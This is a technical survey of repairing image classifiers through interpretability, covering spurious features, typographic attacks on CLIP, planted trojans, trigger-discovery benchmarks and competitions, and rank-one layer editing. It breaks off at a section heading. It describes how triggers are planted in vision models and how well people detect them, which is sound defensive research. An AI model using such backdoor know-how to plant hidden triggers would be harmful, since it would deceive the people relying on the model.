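# The Track Record of Interpretability-Driven Repairs in Vision and Classifier Models

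## Faults in image classifiers and what counts as an interpretability-driven repair

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "hummingbird" or "fire engine". Most current ones are neural networks. Developers adjust millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it gives the right answers on a large collection of labelled pictures, instead of writing rules for each label. A network trained this way can give right answers for a bad reason. If nearly all the cows in the collection stood on pasture, the network may rely on the grass to identify cows and fail to recognize one on a beach.

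Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Some researchers have used it to repair models by finding the part that causes a fault and changing only that part. In the rest of this report, a repair is interpretability-driven if someone chose where or how to change the model by analysing what its components do.

### From pixels to class scores

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation.

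The last step is the easiest to write down. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, give the score of class k for an image x as

score_k(x) = w_k1·φ_1(x) + w_k2·φ_2(x) + … + w_kD·φ_D(x) + b_k

where the φ's are the D activations of the layer before last, the w's are the weights that tie them to class k, and b_k is a constant. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Because the score is a sum, one can read off how much each activation added to it, and take some of it away again.

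The activation that stands for "grass" can be hard to find. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) explains in a review of the field that several neurons may encode the same concept, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for a direction instead, which is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's activations whose value rises when the concept is in the picture. Here, "component" means a neuron, a layer's weights, a direction, or one of the attention heads described below.

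Two network designs recur. One is the convolutional network, such as VGG or ResNet, in which each convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights at every position in the image. The layer's output is a grid with a list of activations at each position, so a researcher can identify the cells that cover a wheel or a patch of snow.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has much less of this spatial structure built in. The model cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state represents the whole image. The layers then alternate between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each block adds its output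 to the token's current vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head computes a weight for every token in the image and outputs the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The weights sum to one. If a head puts most of the class token's weight on patches that contain lettering, what it adds to the class token comes mostly from the lettering. ViT-Base, the smallest standard model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 heads to examine.

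Because layers and heads add their outputs together, the final image representation can be split into their individual contributions. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this to test which blocks matter. They ablated, or switched off, blocks by replacing each one's direct contribution to the output with its average over many images (other researchers set it to zero). Ablating all the MLP blocks of one large model at once lowered its accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all but the last four attention layers also changed little. These results explain why searches for a responsible head tend to concentrate on the late layers. However, the tests measure only direct contributions, so early layers may still be needed because they feed later ones.

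### Classification with CLIP

An ordinary classifier can assign only the classes its developers trained it on, whereas CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well an image and a text match. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs (here, N = 32,768) and raises the cosine for the N true pairs while lowering it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

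This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the classes being identified. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the results through the text encoder. The image encoder converts the image to a vector, and the model picks the class whose text vector is closest. On ImageNet, the standard dataset with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching a well-known ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

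Radford and colleagues point out that the text vectors play the role of the weights w in the formula above, so the text encoder can supply a final layer for any list of classes. A repair to the image encoder therefore carries over whatever the classes are. It may also carry over to larger systems that answer questions about pictures, because developers have built CLIP's image encoders into them, along with the encoders' faults.

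### Spurious features

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) uses "prediction rule" to mean a dependence of the classifier's output on some concept in the input, such as "road suggests car". Some rules rely on a spurious feature, which correlates with a label in the training data but does not define it.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A bird feeder is a correlated feature for "hummingbird" if the two often appear together, although a feeder does not imply a hummingbird. It becomes spurious if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful if the classifier answers "hummingbird" when shown a feeder with no bird. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, and part of one in another 15%. Four classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without birds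 as hummingbirds. The same search found 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

More is at stake with medical images. Pahde and colleagues note that in one widely used type of training data, adhesive bandages appear mostly beside benign skin lesions, so a model can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that there is no cancer.

This does not mean that every such dependence should be removed. People use context too, and *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy and hurt some groups more than others. A repair that removes a useful cue may have drawbacks even when it works as intended.

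### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The most common test bed for this fault is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The test images split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

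Label and background together define four groups. They are very unequal: of the 4,795 training images only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average while getting many of these wrong, and the average hides it. Suppose a test set has four groups:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 900 | 99% | 891 |
| Waterbird on water | 900 | 99% | 891 |
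| Landbird on water | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The network labels 1,892 of 2,000 images correctly, an average accuracy of 94.6%. Its worst-group accuracy, defined as the lowest accuracy of any group, is 50%, no better than a coin toss between two labels. The measured figures look much the same. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. (With evenly split test images one might expect a lower average. The usual practice, which *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes, is to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set.)

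The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a repair brought both small groups in the table up to 80% and both large ones down to 95%, worst-group accuracy would rise by 30 points while the average fell to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier, since it may depend on few images. At 50% accuracy on 100 images, the standard error is five points, so a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be due to chance.

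Researchers have had to correct some of the labels in Waterbirds, and its images of waterbirds on land are a narrow sample. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in this minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of PDE, a training method that had done very well on the original version, dropped by about 34.7%. A high score on Waterbirds is decent evidence that a model has stopped relying on these backgrounds, but weaker evidence of anything broader.

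### Typographic attacks

The other recurring fault occurs only in models that can recognize written text. In a typographic attack, someone places a written word in an image and the model classifies the image by the word instead of the object. For example, a cat with the word "goose" across it is classified as a goose. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and OpenAI said at the time that it needs only pen and paper.

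*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports that adding text to the images of ten standard datasets cut CLIP's average accuracy from 61.55% to 34.59%. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) still treat this vulnerability to added text as an unsolved problem in the CLIP encoders inside current vision-language models.

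Accuracy under attack depends on how the experimenters make the attack, which limits comparison across datasets. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) overlays the name of another class at a random place in the image. *Less is More* (2023) uses a harsher attack, writing on each image the name of the class that CLIP most easily confuses with the right one. Digitally added text may also differ from real handwriting. The *SCAM* (2025) dataset addresses this with three versions of each scene: one with a handwritten word, one without it, and one with the word added digitally.

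Santurkar and colleagues regard written words in an image as a spurious feature. Unlike the water behind a bird, however, written words are something many users want CLIP to recognise, for instance to identify a shop from its sign. Researchers who weaken CLIP's ability to read need to check clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images, but even that will miss some of the lost reading ability if those images contain little text.

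### The steps of a repair

In an interpretability-driven repair, researchers find a fault, locate a component responsible for it, and change that component. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, altered the weights of one layer so that snow on a road had the same effect on the model as bare road. In another model, they altered a layer's weights so that the written word "iPod" had the same effect as a blank surface. Other researchers subtract a direction from the activations or ablate a few attention heads. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) add a fourth step, in which they retest the changed model and repeat the cycle if they find another fault.

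The usual remedies skip the middle step. Developers can collect pictures of cows on beaches and fine-tune the model (train it further) on them, retrain it with more weight on the rare groups, or filter the input. *Less is More*, for instance, reports on CLIP models trained on images from which text had been filtered or blurred out. Santurkar and colleagues object that collecting new data and fine-tuning on it is laborious and indirect. Someone who fine-tunes a model on cars with wooden wheels does not know in advance whether it will recognise a scooter with wooden wheels. This is a fair reason to try editing, but it does not show which method gives the better model.

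The boundary between interpretability-driven repair and ordinary training is not always sharp. One method that *Reveal to Revise* tests takes a direction inside the network that encodes a bandage, uses it to mark the bandage's pixels in each image, and then fine-tunes the model with a penalty for sensitivity to those pixels. The fine-tuning is ordinary training, but the repair counts as interpretability-driven because an analysis of the network's internals determined what to penalise. The same training with hand-drawn masks would not count. Nor would it count if a researcher noticed the bandage problem on a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that influenced a prediction, and then gathered better data, because interpretability would have helped only with the diagnosis.

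### Two questions for every case

Evaluating a repair means checking both whether it fixed the fault and whether it harmed other behaviour. For typographic attacks, Liu and colleagues formally define the aim as finding the smallest set of components to change that keeps error on attacked images below one limit and error on clean images below another. Hufe and colleagues set the second limit in advance and stop disabling heads before accuracy on clean images falls by a full percentage point. Without such a limit, accuracy on clean images can fall much further. In one test, *Reveal to Revise* applied the pixel penalty to a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to rely on planted text. Accuracy on images containing that text rose from 35.6% to 75.7%, but accuracy on the original test images fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the misleading feature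 will appear in use.

To test whether knowledge of a model's internals improved a repair, researchers need to compare the repair with a baseline, which is the best method for the same task that has the same information but does not analyze the model's components. They also need to tune the baseline as carefully as the repair. Comparing the repair only with the unrepaired model is not enough, because almost any sensible method improves on a model with a known fault.

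The right baseline for an interpretability-driven repair depends on the labels the repair used, including any used to find the component it changes or to decide how strongly to change it. Some methods require a background label for every training image, others only for a small validation set, and others need only a single edited picture. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sorts methods by how many of these group labels they use. On Waterbirds, group DRO, which trains on whichever group is doing worst and needs group labels throughout, reaches 91.4% worst-group accuracy. The method in *Just Train Twice*, which needs group labels only for the validation set, reaches 86.7%. A repair that scored 87% would be clearly worse than group DRO and about equal to Just Train Twice.

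## Whether interpretability tools reveal the fault

A test set often fails to reveal a classifier's faults, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same misleading cues. Researchers have used interpretability tools to look for faults more directly, and have found real ones in well-known datasets and models. In controlled experiments, however, people using the same kinds of tool have often missed faults that the experimenters had planted.

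### How the tools work

A saliency map begins with one image and one class score, and gives every pixel a number for its part in that score. The simplest version uses the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Gradients are noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise n to the image N times and averages the results:

map(x) = (1/N) · [gradient at (x + n_1) + … + gradient at (x + n_N)]

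Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's score back through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among that layer's inputs until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

With any of these tools, a user can check whether the evidence for "cow" lies on the animal or on the grass. But the user needs a picture that contains the misleading feature and has to recognise that feature as misleading.

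Feature visualization doesn't need such a picture. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the activation of a chosen neuron, or the score for a chosen class, is as high as possible. If the artificial image for "hummingbird" contained something like a red feeder, the user would have reason to suspect that the model relies on feeders to identify hummingbirds.

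Feature synthesis, which includes feature visualization, covers any method that builds an input from scratch to produce a chosen behaviour. An adversarial patch, for example, is a small picture that an optimiser adjusts until pasting it into almost any photograph makes the model classify the photograph as a bullfrog. Patches made pixel by pixel can be hard to recognise as anything. The method called robust feature-level adversaries instead adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, so its patches tend to resemble objects.

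### Faults that researchers found with these tools

The best-known discovery comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a neural network with an older type of model based on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and both were accurate on horses. The LRP heatmaps for the neural network marked the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector model marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

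They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The result is strong because the two interventions confirmed what the heatmap only suggested.

Experts found the tag by examining heatmaps one by one, which Lapuschkin and colleagues describe as laborious and costly. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), reduces this work by computing a heatmap for every image of a class and clustering the maps by similarity, so a person has only a few groups to judge. For the Fisher vector model's horse images, it produced four groups: horse and rider, a tag on upright pictures, a tag on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

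SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had learned to treat plain blue padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The padding had been added to make the aeroplane photographs square. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the fault, so even experts with the right heatmaps can overlook one. Someone also still has to judge that blue borders are irrelevant to aeroplanes.

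Other researchers start from neurons. Goh and colleagues came upon typographic attacks while studying single neurons in CLIP, and the search by Neuhaus and colleagues that flagged bird feeders also worked from a network's last layers. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, organised a search of this type around crowdworkers. They took a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool it, because the neurons of such networks are easier for people to interpret. The layer before last has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for each class, so they ranked them:

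importance of neuron j for class k = (average activation of j on images the model labels k) × w_kj

For each of 232 ImageNet classes, workers saw the five neurons with the highest average contribution to the class score. Each neuron came with the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of those images, and versions altered to exaggerate whatever the neuron detects. Five workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object or to something else, and the majority decided. Across 1,160 tasks and 5,800 judgements, the workers marked 160 neurons in 93 classes as spurious.

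Singla and Feizi then added noise to the regions that these neurons marked. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions cut it by less than 5%. They warn that the method may miss features that have no specific location in the image.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, they found 630 spurious ones in 357 classes. They used the results to sort images. For an image x in a class with a set S of spurious neurons,

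spuriosity(x) = average over i in S of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

where r_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in rippling water come out at the top of their class and otters on land at the bottom. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest and ten lowest validation images of each class, which they call the spurious gap, was between 10 and 30 points for the 89 models they tested.

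The gaps were similar from model to model, with an average correlation across classes of 0.69. If one model did badly on otters out of water, for example, others usually did too. A catalogue built from one network is therefore useful for others trained on the same data, so people don't need to repeat the work for every model.

Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to repair five models, retraining only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. The spurious gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5%, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3%. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen images did not close the gap, nor did retraining on images the model had misclassified. These are good baselines, but the measure of success favours the method, because the researchers used the same neurons to choose the training images and to define the gap.

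These searches found many faults, but nobody has a complete list of ImageNet's spurious features, so researchers can't tell how many the searches missed. To measure that, they need a fault they already know about.

### Whether people notice a fault they were not told about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created a fault by placing every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures that contained no animal. The researchers found that every saliency method they tried gave weight to the background, and they judged the maps able to diagnose the fault.

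The people who used the maps were less successful. In a separate study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. They rejected models with other defects more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were visibly wrong. A model that relies on a spurious feature may still produce labels that look right, so testers lack that clue when they most need the maps.

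A larger study varied what people knew in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group which spurious signals might be present and told the other nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, or TCAV scores, or a ranking of the most influential training images, or predictions alone. TCAV takes the direction in a network's activations that stands for a named concept, such as "stripes", and measures how strongly a class score depends on it. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

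| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the faulty model. Explanations were still of some use to the others. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4, and those who saw any explanation rated it 3. But a 3 is neutral and would probably not stop a hospital from deploying the model.

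Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations without human judges, on hand and knee X-rays as well as dogs. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the test image contained one, but did poorly with the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it, so a user might try to repair a model that did not have the fault.

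*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a common scale for scoring every type of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Such a score measures whether an explanation contains the information, but the 2020 experiment had already suggested that people may fail to act on it.

Ordinary photographs sometimes help people predict a network's responses better than feature visualizations do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict how strongly part of a network would respond to new images. With feature visualizations, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part, they were significantly more accurate, and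 also faster and more confident. The result held for experts and lay people and across most layers. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reviews this experiment and a later one, and describes feature visualizations as helpful but no more so than natural examples.

This counts against one popular tool more than against looking inside the model. Singla and Feizi also looked inside the model when they used a neuron's activations to choose the photographs they showed crowdworkers. But photographs can only show what a dataset already contains.

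### The trojan-discovery benchmark

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) start from that limit in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They argue that users who already have pictures that reveal the fault may learn as much by checking how the model handles them as by using an interpretability tool. The harder task is to find a fault that no available picture would reveal. To test this, they planted trojans, which are faults in which a chosen trigger produces a chosen wrong answer.

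The model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it for two more passes over the data, with a few altered examples mixed in, to plant 12 trojans of three types:

- Four patch trojans, in which a small picture pasted anywhere in the image is the trigger. A smiley emoji made the model answer "bullfrog".
- Four style trojans, in which the whole image takes on a texture, such as jaguar fur or jellybeans.
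- Four natural-feature trojans, in which the trigger is an object already in the photograph. The researchers edited no pixels here and simply relabelled pictures containing, say, a fork as "cicada".

They altered one image in 3,000 for each patch or style and relabelled one in 1,500 for each natural object. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches then worked on 92% to 98% of images and the styles on 82% to 100%. The natural objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

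The first test used images that already contained the trigger, an advantage saliency methods would not have in practice. Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 images with patches, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19, and measured how well each map correlated with the true position of the patch. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the model. Most methods struggled to beat it. Five did modestly better on average, and only occlusion did so consistently. No people took part in this test, and a map with a poor correlation might still draw a viewer's attention to the patch. Even so, a method that uses the model's internals should easily beat an edge detector.

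The second test withheld the trigger and involved people. The researchers applied seven existing synthesis methods: the robust feature-level adversaries and adversarial patches described above, four versions of feature visualization, and TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct trojan triggers. They also added two of their own. One fine-tunes a whole image generator to produce patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 pieces of real photographs for those that affect the network most like the synthetic patches.

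For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own 100 participants, and another 100 saw the output of all nine. Guessing would give 12.5%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the four trojans of each type averaged:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
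| Feature visualization, inner neurons (Fourier) | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, class score (Fourier) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons (CPPN) | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, class score (CPPN) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
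| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

(Fourier and CPPN are two ways of representing the artificial picture while the optimiser adjusts it.)

No single method reached 50% overall, and on average the two new ones did not beat the best old one. Results varied widely, however. With the best methods, about four in five people identified the natural objects, and almost nobody could identify the styles. TABOR scored 27% on styles, probably by luck. Its pictures looked like noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

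The results on inner neurons are the most discouraging for repairs. Pictures of the inner neurons that contributed most to the target class helped people no more than pictures of the class score itself, and with the CPPN method they helped much less. Casper and colleagues think a trigger usually acts through patterns across many neurons, and that looking at neurons one at a time turns up distracting features. Anyone making an interpretability-driven repair has to find a component to change, so they cannot avoid this problem by studying only the output.

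### The 2024 competition

The group then held a competition to beat the 49% record on the 12 trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. Yun and colleagues set a new record by improving the fine-tuned generator. By then, several methods had helped people find every patch and natural object, but people still could not find the styles.

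A second challenge removed the multiple-choice options. The organisers had planted four more natural-feature trojans and kept the triggers secret. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could use any means but had only one guess per trojan. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. SNAFUE had scored 77% on natural objects in the survey, so the list of options may have helped people a lot, though four trojans are too few to be sure.

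One of the two perfect entries, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, produced words instead of pictures. It learns a linear map from CLIP's vectors to the activations of the model under study, which turns any word into a direction in that model. It then measures how sensitive each class score is to each direction and lists the words to which the trojaned model is more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet model.

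Having a clean model to compare with the trojaned one is a large advantage. The other perfect entry, from Yun and colleagues, also used one. Someone investigating a natural fault rarely has a clean model, because another model trained on the same data has probably picked up the same fault, as Wang and colleagues found with their 89 models. The competition therefore shows that people can find the difference between two models, which is easier than finding a fault in a single model.

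More recent contests have set different tasks. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series. The paper also lists earlier competitions, including TrojAI, a series of 27 tasks that the US standards agency NIST ran from 2020 to 2024. In the first TrojAI rounds, entrants mainly had to decide whether a model contained a trojan. Knowing this is useful for security, but planning a repair also requires knowing what the trigger is.

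### Whether planted faults are a fair test

All these experiments use planted faults, which may differ from natural ones. A model that learns to use grass as evidence for cows does so from thousands of ordinary pictures, and the dependence may be weak, diffuse or mixed up with useful cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) includes the caveat that evaluations of this kind might not carry over to real cases.

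Casper and colleagues defend the use of trojans mainly because the experimenter knows the right answer. With a natural fault, a convincing explanation may be wrong, and nobody can check it against the truth. They add that an ordinary test set reveals neither a trojan nor an unknown natural fault. They also consider the natural-feature trojans fairly realistic, since a network learns to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way that any ImageNet model learns to associate forks with food. But they concede that not all real faults resemble trojans, and call the benchmark "a basic sanity check".

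It is less clear whether this difference makes the benchmark easier or harder than real debugging. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create a very strong association, so real debugging may be much harder. If so, success on the benchmark is weak evidence that a tool would find real faults, though failure is still worrying. However, their results do not fit this explanation neatly. People most easily found the natural objects, which were the weakest triggers and worked less than half the time, and hardly found the styles at all, even though they were among the strongest. Whether the trigger is a recognisable object seems to matter more than how strongly the model responds to it. The natural-object questions may also have been easier because they offered words as options where the others offered images. The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues fits the same pattern,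 since saliency maps could reveal a tag but not a blurred background.

In another respect, the benchmark is too hard on the older tools, because it tests for faults that no available picture would reveal. Most spurious features are, by definition, present in the training data. Lapuschkin, Singla, Wang and their colleagues found source tags, blue padding and otters in water by sorting the pictures in the right way. The searches that worked best on real datasets used a network's internals to choose which real photographs to look at, and left the final judgement to people.

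SNAFUE offers some evidence that synthesis can also find natural faults. Casper and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 with no planted faults. It found that pasting a cat onto an image of an envelope could make the model label it "carton", and that pasting a young child onto a bicycle built for two could make the model label it "tricycle". Without human help, it also reproduced all nine such attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier ImageNet work. But when they mixed the benchmark's four patch triggers into its candidate images, SNAFUE ranked the correct trigger in its top ten for only two of the four.

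## Rewriting a prediction rule in one layer's weights

Once someone knows what a classifier gets wrong, they can try to change the responsible part directly. Santurkar and colleagues edited one layer's weights so that the later layers treat a snowy road as a bare one. If the edited layer represents snow similarly in every picture, an edit made with one photograph of a police van should also help with school buses and fire trucks.

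They adapted the method from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* by Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), who used it on networks that generate pictures. With a handful of examples, Bau and colleagues made one network draw trees on top of church towers and another put hats on horses.

### A layer as a memory

At each position in an image, a convolutional layer takes a list of activations and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Bau and colleagues call the input a key, k, and the output a value, v, so v = Wk. In one layer they describe, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304, which form a 3 × 3 patch with 256 activations at each point. Similar content in different pictures tends to produce similar keys, so a key is roughly the network's code for a concept. On this view, W is a memory that returns a value for each key.

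The idea is easiest to see if all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Then one can build the memory as

W = v_1·k_1ᵀ + v_2·k_2ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k_2 leaves only v_2. Real keys overlap and far outnumber the layer's dimensions, so the layer can't store every pair exactly. Bau and colleagues therefore treat the trained W as the matrix that minimizes the total squared error, Σ‖v_i − W·k_i‖².

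To change a rule, the user picks a key k\* and a new value v\* for it. The new matrix W' has to return v\* for k\* exactly, and it should add as little error as possible for everything else. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, and let C = KKᵀ. The original weights satisfy

W·C = V·Kᵀ

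Adding the constraint adds one term to the right-hand side:

W'·C = V·Kᵀ + Λ·k\*ᵀ

Replacing V·Kᵀ with W·C and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C records which directions are common among the keys. The vector C⁻¹k\* sets the direction of the change, where k\* is the chosen key. Λ has one entry for each output of the layer, which sets how far the corresponding row of W moves. In a purely linear layer, Λ is the required change in output, v\* − W·k\*, divided by the number k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, which makes this a rank-one edit.

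### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs that copies its input has the identity matrix I as its weight matrix W. The edit should make the key (0,1) produce (1,0) instead of (0,1).

Suppose the layer has handled only the keys (1,0) and (0,1), once each. Then C = I, and C⁻¹k\* is simply (0,1). The required change in output is (1,0) − (0,1) = (1,−1), so Λ = (1,−1) and

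W' = [[1,1],[0,0]]

The key (1,0) still gives (1,0). But a key that mixes the two, (1,1), now gives (2,0).

Now suppose the layer has also handled the key (1,1) a hundred times. C becomes [[101,100],[100,101]], and C⁻¹k\* points along (−100,101), which is almost perpendicular to (1,1), so the edit hardly changes the output for that key. The new matrix is about [[0.01,1],[0.99,0]], and it approaches [[0,1],[1,0]] as (1,1) becomes more common.

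| Key | Original output | Output after the edit with C = I | Output after the edit when (1,1) is very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1), the edited key | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) |

C reduces the edit's effect on the common key but increases its effect on the rare one. In a real network, an edit could therefore change how the model handles an uncommon concept that overlaps with the edited one, while accuracy over a large test set barely changes.

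### From generators to classifiers

With a generator, a user can paste the new object into a picture to show what they want. Santurkar and colleagues had to find another source of keys and values for a classifier. They use a pair of images, which they call an exemplar: an ordinary picture x, such as a van on a road, and an altered copy x' in which snow covers the road. The keys come from x', just before the chosen layer, and the values come from x, just after it. The edit then solves

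minimise over Λ: Σ ‖v\*_ij − f(k\*_ij; W')‖, where W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

The sum runs over all positions (i,j) in a set S, and the symbols mean the following:

- S is the set of positions in the layer's grid that the concept covers.
- k\*_ij is the key at position (i,j) in the altered picture, and v\*_ij is the value at the same position in the original.
- f is the whole layer, including the steps after the multiplication by W.
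- d is the top eigenvector of the keys, meaning the single direction that best captures what they share. It takes the place of k\*, because the keys for one patch of snow differ slightly from each other.
- C is the sum of k·kᵀ over the keys from a large set of ordinary images.

Since f is not linear, no formula gives Λ directly, so an optimiser has to find it step by step. The edit uses no class labels. In a ResNet, the researchers edit only the last layer of each block, because the network adds the block's input back to its output, which would weaken or cancel an edit made earlier in the block.

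The method counts as interpretability-driven because the direction of the change comes from the network's own representation of the concept. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and keeping whichever worked best on validation images, so that choice was not interpretability-driven.

### Snow and "iPod"

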